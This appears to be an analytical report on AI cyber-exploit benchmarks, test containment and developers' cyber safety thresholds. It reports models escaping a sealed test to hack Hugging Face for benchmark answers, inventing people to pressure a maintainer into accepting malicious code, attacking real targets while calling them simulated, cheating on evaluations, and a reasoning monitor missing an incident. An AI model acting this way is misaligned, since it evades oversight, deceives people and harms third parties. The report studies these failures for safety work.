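Tests built on known flaws become less useful over time. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company had concluded by late 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells AI attack testing, and it reached its conclusion before harder tests such as *ExploitBench* existed. Astra has since got a perfect score on *ExploitBench*, though contamination may have inflated the score.

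Letting a model hunt for unknown flaws in real software avoids both problems. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview because no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough, according to Cheng and colleagues, who call the results qualitative. Irregular argues that such hunts can't replace a benchmark because the outcome depends on the choice of software, the timing, the tools and luck. The conflicting curl scans are an example of this. Once a flaw is public, nobody can repeat the hunt under the same conditions.

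A flaw found this way may also be useless to an attacker. The faulty code might not run in a normal setup of the software, or the attacker's input might never reach it. In a test that starts with a goal, such as reading a private file, finding such a flaw earns no credit.

### How FrontierCyber makes the hunt repeatable

Each challenge specifies a system, a goal and a starting position, which includes the model's tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the model starts with control of an app that has no special permissions on a physical phone, and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder by any route. Success is proved by a hidden flag that the model can read only by achieving the goal. Unlike ExploitGym, these challenges don't assign a flaw, so no judge has to decide whether the model used it.

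Some challenges use an old version of a program with a known flaw, so they test N-day exploitation rather than discovery. Irregular labels these challenges separately in the benchmark, but its published totals for Astra and Sol include them, so Astra's 86 successes are not a count of zero-days.

#### Guessing the difficulty

Nobody knows how hard a challenge is when it has no known solution. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely researchers have already examined the code, the strength of the protections and the likely number of steps. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. After the runs, it checks the predictions against the models' results.

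Evidence of partial progress helps with this check. On one phone, Irregular installed an app with a distinctive name that the browser had no legitimate way to access. If a model working through the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past a boundary, even if it never reaches the goal. Experts review ambiguous cases with help from an AI grader, so partial credit is less certain than a captured flag.

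#### Dated snapshots

Real systems change, so Irregular freezes the challenges, software versions and scoring rules in a dated snapshot. It says that model comparisons are valid only on the same snapshot and at the same time. The timing must match because a flaw can become public while the snapshot stays the same. For example, one bug fix appeared 55 minutes before a run, and a model that started two hours earlier would have had a harder task.

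Comparing scores across snapshots can be misleading, as Sol's results show. Irregular reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in an earlier run. On the later snapshot, Sol solved 34 of 226 (15%). The added challenges alone could explain the rise. Astra's 38% is about four times Sol's older score, but 2.5 times Sol's score on the same snapshot. Irregular confirms that the two models faced the same snapshot but does not say whether it ran them at the same time.

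### What Astra solved

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 15% | 38% |

Astra did much better than Sol. According to OpenAI, Irregular also estimated that each of Astra's successes across its tests cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

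The difficulty bands are less convincing, because both models solved Hard challenges more often than Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on either. The predictions may be poor, or what makes a task hard for a person may not make it hard for a model. Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach, which only works if the levels are in the right order. Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is therefore good evidence that it can break into many real systems, but weak evidence about how difficult those systems were.

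The lack of Elite successes is also only weak evidence of a limit. A model with a 20% chance of succeeding at each of the seven challenges would fail all of them 21% of the time.

Irregular calls its challenges independent, but the suite combines a range of systems with a range of goals. A model could plausibly use a single new flaw in a database server to solve several challenges, which would make the effective sample smaller than 226. Publishing the number of distinct flaws behind the 86 successes would help clarify this.

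Its three case studies show that at least some of the successes were serious. Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system and ran its own code on the server, including on the latest release. It modified text messages on an up-to-date phone through an app that was only allowed to read them. It also ran code inside a common browser, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge.

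A smaller OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets modelled on software the company uses internally. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one.

### Can Astra defeat hardened targets?

Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target (roughly, one with all its strongest protections enabled). Yet OpenAI reports that Astra defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

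OpenAI's own experts ran those assessments. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety and checked its results. They were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. In the browser test, Astra found several zero-days and after 29 hours had an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the build they had given it lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, and Astra adapted its exploit to that release in another 12 hours. In the operating system test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

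These results are compatible with Irregular's, because the conditions were so different:

- *Resources.* OpenAI let Astra use web access and up to 64 subagents, which are extra copies of the model working on parts of the task. Irregular's runs had no public internet access, and its report does not state their time or token limits.
- *Information.* OpenAI supplied the source code. On Irregular's phones, models had to reconstruct code from the installed software.
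- *Starting position.* Astra already had an account on OpenAI's operating system target. Some FrontierCyber challenges start with nothing but the ability to send the phone a text message.
- *The meaning of "hardened".* Irregular doesn't say which of its targets were fully hardened. The label must require more than current software, since Astra broke into the latest release of a database system. Even OpenAI's experts at first missed the absence of some protections from their browser.

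Gooding rightly warns against conflating the two sets of results. OpenAI's evidence counts for more on whether Astra can ever defeat a hardened target, because a single verified success is enough to show that it can. The success against the stable browser release is especially important because it removes the most obvious objection to the first success. Outsiders cannot yet check either success, because OpenAI is withholding the product names while the makers fix the flaws.

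Neither source gives a good estimate of how often Astra would succeed. OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" assessments but describes the results of only two, so readers don't know how many other targets Astra failed to defeat. The number matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems. The best way to settle the disagreement would be to run Irregular's hardest challenges with the resources OpenAI gave Astra.

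### Scoring stolen money

SCONE-bench also combines discovery and exploitation, but it measures success in dollars. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built it from 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model gets a contract's source code, details such as its token balances, and a private copy of the blockchain from a chosen moment. It has an hour to find a flaw and write a program that takes money. An attempt succeeds if the model gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency.

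Across the whole set, ten models together exploited 207 contracts and took $550 million in simulated funds. To limit contamination, the researchers also reported results for contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training cutoffs. The three best models together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. Cheng and colleagues later tested models on 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model.

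#### What money measures

A pass/fail score doesn't show how much a model stole. On one contract, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both passed, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it went after many more of the places where the same flaw appeared. The amount stolen can also still distinguish models after they have solved every task.

Testing on real systems also lets testers compare an attack's revenue with its cost. Xiao, Killian and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two zero-days, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. This showed in October 2025 that an automated search could cover its own cost. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to steal about $1,000.

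#### What money distorts

The amount stolen depends mostly on how much money a contract holds. The researchers found no meaningful link between the amount stolen and any of their measures of a flaw's complexity. Two of the 19 contracts in the post-cutoff results account for 92% of the value, so a model that exploited all the others but missed those two would get only 8% of the money.

Growth rates based on revenue have the same problem. In about a year, the best results on the post-cutoff contracts rose 28-fold, from 2% of contracts to 56%, while revenue rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Cheng and colleagues report that revenue has since doubled every 0.7 months. The new set has only 12 contracts, so one large theft can change that doubling time a lot, which makes it a poor guide to how fast models are gaining skill.

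Timing also changes the score without changing the skill required. One of the two zero-days was worth about $2,500 when the models found it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June 2025, when more money was available to steal.

Reporting the share of available money that a model takes from each contract, alongside the total, would reduce this distortion. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's profit with the real attacker's in 200 past incidents. GPT-5.5 averaged 44% of the attacker's profit and GPT-5.4 averaged 43%, but GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in total while GPT-5.4 took $25.3 million. The difference in dollars probably comes from a few very large incidents, since the median theft in the full dataset was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. However, the researchers cap the share at 100%, so a model gets no credit for stealing more than the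 original attacker did.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe SCONE-bench results as a lower bound on the economic impact of models' wider cyber abilities. That seems too strong. The researchers had already selected contracts with exploitable flaws, while a real attacker would have to find such contracts among many safe ones. Smart contracts are also unusual in that their code is often public and a successful exploit directly yields money. The dollar totals show what a model could take from these contracts in a simulation, but they are weak evidence of the harm it could do by spying on a company or shutting down a hospital.

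### What a joint score hides

Separate tests of discovery and exploit development leave out the decisions that connect them. On a phone with hundreds of components, a model has to choose which to examine, recognise which flaws could help it reach the goal, and abandon the rest. Supplying the flaw removes most of that work, and asking only for a list of flaws doesn't test whether the model can use them. Astra's successes on FrontierCyber are good evidence that it can make these decisions well enough to break into real systems.

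Failures are much harder to interpret than successes. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested models on 22 smart-contract thefts that happened after every model's release. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but no agent completed an exploit in any of 110 attempts. A pass/fail test that required both finding and exploiting a flaw would have given every agent zero, the same score as a model that found no flaws.

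Even if we know that the agents failed after discovery, we don't know why. Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts on SCONE-bench a few months earlier, but it was given starting funds, token balances and eight attempts per contract. Peng and colleagues made agents look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed, so the agents may have failed at this preparation rather than at exploiting the flaw. Mythos Preview later exploited all 12 newer contracts, which shows how quickly such a result can become outdated, though it too had the easier set-up.

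CyberChainBench scores detection and exploitation separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did almost equally well on detection, scoring 37.2% and 37.5%. When Huang and colleagues told the models which function was vulnerable and what kind of flaw it had, Gemini scored 20.2% on exploitation and GPT-5.5 scored 43.7%. A joint test might also have ranked GPT-5.5 higher, but it would not have shown that Gemini's weakness was in exploitation.

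FrontierCyber's records of partial progress could provide some of this information, but Irregular's report on Astra gives only the share of challenges solved. Testers can learn more by retesting models that missed a zero-day another model found. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, testers can give those models a description of it and the old version of the software. If a model then exploits the flaw, it failed earlier because it hadn't found it.

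## Keeping exploit tests contained

To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards, give it hacking tools and set a goal that it can reach only by breaking into something. They often connect it to the internet, since a real attacker would have access. A capable model could also do outsiders the most harm under these conditions. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) warned that models become harder to test safely as they become more capable. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real people and organisations during security tests.

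### How the tests reached outsiders

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) describes the test environment as highly isolated, with no direct internet access. The models escaped it, guessed that Hugging Face might store ExploitGym's solutions, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that they were fixated on passing the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whose model was responsible, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later.

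OpenAI's technical report says that in May, agents had used a piece of internal software to communicate with one another, and that in early July they had compromised the same software, causing an outage. Either incident would have been a good reason to tighten the environment before the attack.

UK AISI's incident happened later that month, in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The institute stopped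 all the runs within about an hour of noticing the behaviour, which had by then gone on for up to three days.

In some of those runs, faulty instructions had made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in runs where agents had everything they needed. UK AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment.

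Anthropic disclosed four more incidents between July and September, all in tests built by Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company unintentionally left internet access available. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked real systems.

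Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when the researchers reran it.

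Such behaviour is rare per run. The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. The rate must be higher among runs that actually had internet access. Even when events are rare, a company that tests on this scale will see them.

OpenAI's test environment was sealed but still failed, Irregular's was open by mistake, and UK AISI's was open on purpose. No single fix would have prevented all three failures. UK AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

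### What the changes cost in realism

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most testing by October 1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out similar rules for its own staff and for outside testers.

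#### Internet access

UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests and now requires a justification for it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had allowed access so that models could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Without it, a model can use only what the testers supply, so its score may understate what it could do for an attacker.

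Nobody has published a measurement that isolates this effect. Sol's ExploitGym score fell slightly when OpenAI moved to the offline version, but the budget changed too. Testers could recover some realism by supplying common tools and documentation. But imitating the internet more fully might backfire, because Anthropic's internal model had already mistaken the real internet for a replica.

#### Live monitoring

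Monitoring reduces realism less, because the model can work normally until it tries something prohibited. Anthropic's new classifier blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. However, an attack on the target can look like an attack on the test environment, so a false alarm may end a legitimate attempt. Testers should report such runs as interrupted, because counting them as failures would make the model look less capable than it is.

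Monitors can also misclassify behaviour. Anthropic tested one kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they also block the work that testers want to measure. With the safeguards on, GPT-5.5 could not start most ExploitGym tasks. A monitor that blocks only actions outside the test's scope interferes much less with the test.

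#### Test design

Anthropic now asks testers to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. A false claim gives the model a reason to treat its observations as unreliable. Explicit limits make a test less realistic, since criminals are unlikely to set any, and the limits may rule out an unexpected route that a real intruder would take.

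Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that every task is solvable in principle, and UK AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. Both found that agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. Requiring solvability conflicts more directly with realism. If applied strictly, it would exclude some of the most informative tests, including Zero Energy and much of FrontierCyber, because nobody knew in advance whether they could be solved. It would be better to keep these tests, assume that models will look for a way out, and give them the strongest isolation.

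#### Pauses

OpenAI tightened its tests and also paused some training, because models practise long tasks in simulated environments during training too. It stopped some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted one on August 28. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused internal work with Astra wherever its stricter controls were not yet in place.

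Pausing tests delays the results but does not make the tests less realistic. When an outside organization runs the tests, a pause also lets developers release models that have not been through them, as they could while UK AISI's riskiest tests were on hold for about two months.

### OpenAI's shortcut test

OpenAI also tested whether its models would behave like this again. It ran ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulated environment with honeypots, where a model could either work on the assigned exploit or try to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to compromise the infrastructure in 56% of trials. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

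These figures measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do. Astra beat Sol on *ExploitBench*, ExploitGym and FrontierCyber, so its zero is very unlikely to reflect a lack of skill. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) draws the same distinction, defining a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause harm, not of specific capabilities. Either can be high while the other is low. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model may be dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user. Astra's zero is therefore no reason to lower an estimate of what it could do for an attacker.

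The result of zero attempts is weaker evidence of good conduct than it looks, because OpenAI does not say how many trials it ran. Zero attempts in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, 141,000 runs would contain about 140 attempts.

Conduct also varies a lot between tests. Sol tried the shortcut in more than half of OpenAI's trials but took unsanctioned action in only 3% of its runs at UK AISI. In September, UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face attack, so Astra may behave best in situations that resemble that attack.

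A model may also behave worse in a simulation if it thinks nobody can get hurt. When Anthropic recreated its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for an attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 gave the same justification while attacking real targets.

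#### What a shortcut does to the score

Shortcuts also make ability harder to measure. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 exploit tasks honestly and passes 20 more by stealing the answers. Its score is 50% if the stolen answers count, 30% if they count as failures, and 37.5% if the tester drops those tasks. None of these scores is clearly right, because nobody knows how many of the 20 the model could have solved honestly.

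Looking for a shortcut also leaves less of the computing budget for the assigned flaws, and OpenAI's models used substantial computing power to get online. But breaking out of a sealed environment and into a well-known company is better evidence of attack ability than solving most ExploitGym tasks. Testers should therefore leave the shortcut out of the exploit score and report it separately, as evidence of both conduct and ability. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem is common.

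### What evaluators publish

Publishing test materials lets others check a result, but it can help attackers and spoil the test for later models. Lee and Brumley released *ExploitBench* openly, Irregular keeps its tasks private, and OpenAI published Astra's results against hardened targets without naming the products.

The Hugging Face attack adds a reason to withhold solutions, because a model may search for them during a test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the tasks but keeping the working exploits offline.

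Deciding whether to publish transcripts is harder, because a record of a successful attack may also serve as instructions for another. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. It gave METR much wider private access, initially for eight weeks, including to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with METR. Outside scrutiny is valuable here because Anthropic initially misinterpreted the incidents.

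The case for disclosing that an incident happened is stronger. UK AISI notified GitHub, the code-hosting service involved, and then published its report so that other evaluators could learn from it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. The search found three incidents, and further work in August found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

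A proposed US law might not require such disclosures. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the attack as an example of the danger. But the bill requires developers to report only certain severe events that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

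## How safety frameworks define cyber thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. OpenAI and Google both have a formal threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's mostly concerns what a model can do by itself, while Google's concerns how much more harm attackers could do with the model's help. Neither company has a threshold for exploit development alone. Anthropic's public record of changes to its policy contains no reference to a cyber threshold.

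### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It calls capabilities High if they significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if they create a new kind of risk.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of attacks. The framework gives two ways of doing this: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

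- *The zero-day condition.* With tools, the model can find flaws and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems", all "without human intervention".
- *The novel-attack condition.* Given only a high-level goal, the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

A High rating requires strong security around the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI reasoned that a model good at hacking and able to work alone for long periods might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that the company uses to manage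 every other risk. This concern proved justified fifteen months later, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. It had not specified them in 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was Critical, it still linked to the 2025 version. It had promised to revise the framework two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

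In November, OpenAI published a separate account of its safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Both a model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The account fills part of the gap, but the exact wording of the 2025 definitions matters because OpenAI used them to judge Astra.

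### What the two Critical conditions test

The zero-day condition counts only flaws that a model both finds and exploits, so a model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them could get the same result as one with the opposite strengths. *ExploitBench* and ExploitGym give the model the flaw, so even a perfect score on both would not show that it meets this condition. A test like FrontierCyber, where the model has to find its own way in, comes much closer to testing this condition.

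A model that specialised in N-days could be very dangerous without being Critical. One that turned every published patch into a working exploit within an hour but never discovered a flaw would have no zero-days, and attacking out-of-date machines through known flaws is hardly a novel strategy. It wouldn't quite fit either example of a High model, because one requires a whole operation and the other requires discovery. It would probably still be High, because writing exploits by hand is clearly a bottleneck and the framework introduces those examples with the word "including", but the rating would depend on reading that word generously. High seems the lowest rating such a model should get, given that Xiao and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to N-days.

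A model could meet the novel-attack condition without a zero-day, or even a new exploit. OpenAI gives new zero-days and new methods of command and control (ways of directing compromised machines) as examples of novelty, so other kinds should count too. A model might combine a leaked password, a careless permission setting and a trusted internal tool into an attack route nobody had anticipated. UK AISI's Zero Energy range has no planted route, so it tests for something like this.

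However, OpenAI has not made clear whether the plan has to be new or the steps do. If a new combination of familiar steps is enough, the threshold is fairly low, because breaking into an unfamiliar network nearly always takes some improvisation. Requiring at least one new step would make the threshold much higher, and most of the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in late 2026 would not meet it.

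### Borderline cases

#### "Hardened"

OpenAI separates High from Critical partly by the terms "reasonably hardened" and "hardened", but its table of thresholds defines neither. Even OpenAI's experts find "hardened" difficult to apply, since their "hardened" browser for Astra at first lacked some of the official release's protections.

For a company network, it matters whether "hardened" includes defenders who respond to alerts. Suppose a network has up-to-date software and good settings, but nobody reads the alerts, so an intruder could explore it for two days undisturbed. If "hardened" covers only software and settings, a model that sets off many alerts could still meet the novel-attack condition on this network. If it also requires defenders who respond, there is little public evidence about whether any model meets the condition, because few tests include such defenders.

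#### "Many" and "critical"

The zero-day condition does not specify whether "many" is a count or a share of the systems tried, or who picks the systems. A model that breaks into 5 of 5 systems may well be more dangerous than one that breaks into 10 of 100. Some systems also matter more than others, so an exploit for one operating system that hospitals, banks and armies share could do more damage than exploits for thirty obscure products.

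"Critical systems" could mean the systems a country depends on, such as its power grid, or widely used software such as browsers. In explaining the risk, OpenAI refers to "military or industrial systems" and its own infrastructure, but its expert assessments of Astra used a browser and an operating system. Counting these as critical is reasonable because many important organisations run them, but breaking into a browser is different from shutting down a power station.

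#### "Without human intervention"

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it also restated the zero-day condition more plainly, saying the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is a weaker requirement than the formal wording, because someone who guides one step in ten has intervened but has not guided each step. Claude's work in the 2025 espionage campaign, where people stepped in only for a few key decisions, would not meet the formal wording on this point but might meet the plainer one.

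The paraphrase also leaves out "all severity levels", which is probably an improvement, because the phrase, read literally, would exclude a model that found only the most serious flaws. OpenAI repeated the formal conditions in full later in the same announcement, so it was most likely simplifying for the public rather than lowering the threshold. Still, a model could meet one version and not the other.

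Even the formal wording doesn't fully settle what counts as human intervention. Choosing the target and starting the run can't count, because a person always has to do both. Monitoring the run for safety shouldn't count either, if the person never offers a hint. Telling the model that its exploit failed on the official release is harder to classify. That information is useful, but an attacker working alone would learn it by trying the exploit.

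#### Would numbers be better?

A numerical threshold, such as "exploits 20 of these 25 systems", would be easier to check, but it would soon go out of date, and a developer could train its models to stay just below it. OpenAI instead sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

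Under the framework, OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities because attackers may later find better methods. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on the Astra model when it could not rule out Critical abilities, which is a lower standard of proof than the framework's definitions imply.

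Combining scores with judgment is sensible, but it gives outsiders little to check. OpenAI could publish one case that would count and one that would not for each vague word, and still keep its flexibility.

### Google's single threshold

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, has one formal threshold for cyberattacks, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The uplift is relative to a world without generative AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to a model released in the autumn.

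This definition measures how much a model helps people cause harm. It does not mention discovery, exploits, reliability or stealth, so any mix of abilities could qualify if the added harm were large enough. The model that specialises in N-days is much easier to classify here than under OpenAI's definitions. It would cross the threshold if it let attackers do severe damage that they could not otherwise have done. A model that needs a skilled human partner could also cross the threshold, though such a model would not meet OpenAI's zero-day condition.

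No benchmark measures expected harm, so Google has to estimate who would use the model, how many more attacks they would carry out and how much damage those attacks would do. Suppose it concludes that a model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that causes $500 billion in damage. The added expected harm is $5 billion a year. The definition does not specify whether "severe scale" refers to the $5 billion or the $500 billion, so two teams could agree about every test result and every probability but disagree about whether the model is over the threshold.

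#### Early warning

Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach the formal level before its next full assessment. The framework gives no figure for the cyber alert. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the formal level and plans a response, usually stronger safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from that level, it can raise the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but Google could end up raising the threshold repeatedly, since each new model tends to outscore the last.

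Google added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The new levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misaligned models, but not cyberattacks. Google therefore has no lower formal level for cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI has High below Critical. The new level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness" concerns whether a model can get around its developer's oversight, not whether it can hide on a victim's network.

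#### Safeguards

A model that reaches Google's cyber threshold should have "Security Level 2+", a RAND baseline with added measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google accepts that state hackers might want to steal such a model, but argues that stronger security would probably slow innovation too much to be worthwhile, because automated defences and changes in people's behaviour would limit the harm. This argument is plausible for organisations that update their software quickly, but weaker for owners of routers and industrial controllers that rarely receive updates.

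Before releasing the model to outsiders, Google must also add safeguards against misuse and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not have to do either for internal use or further development, whereas OpenAI's Critical level also covers development. This difference matters particularly for hacking because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. Google's separate rules on misalignment do cover high-risk internal use, so such a model might still be checked.

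Both companies can relax their requirements in response to rivals. Google may decide that releasing a model adds little risk if a similar model with weak safeguards is already public. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Google's, but each company judges for itself whether it has met its own. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, concludes that Google's framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

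### Anthropic's policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and version 3.3 followed on May 26 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's change log refers to thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but not to a threshold for cyberattacks (Anthropic, 2026). This is only moderate evidence that the policy lacks one, because a change log does not list everything in a policy and the entry for the February rewrite is short.

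Anthropic can restrict a model for its hacking ability whether or not its policy sets a cyber threshold. The February rewrite of the policy introduced regular risk reports covering all of the company's deployed models, and an April 2 revision made clear that the company may pause development or take other measures that the policy does not require. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview that same month. This freedom lets a developer respond to dangers that its policy does not define, but without a published cyber threshold, outsiders would have no wording to check a release decision against.

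### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, calls for a framework that documents how a developer assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar framework on "systemic" risks, along with a public summary. In describing these requirements, OpenAI does not mention a threshold for hacking ability in either text. Developers seem to choose their own threshold and then have to explain how they use it.

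OpenAI chose three tiers for cyberattacks. Tier 1 covers roughly what public resources already provide, perhaps with some technical help with attacks that use known methods. Tier 2 resembles the High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats the definition of the Critical threshold almost word for word.

The legal document sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, while the framework's threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI uses the same description of ability for both levels of harm, which differ by a factor of at least a hundred, so the description is unlikely to be a precise estimate of the ability needed to cause either one.

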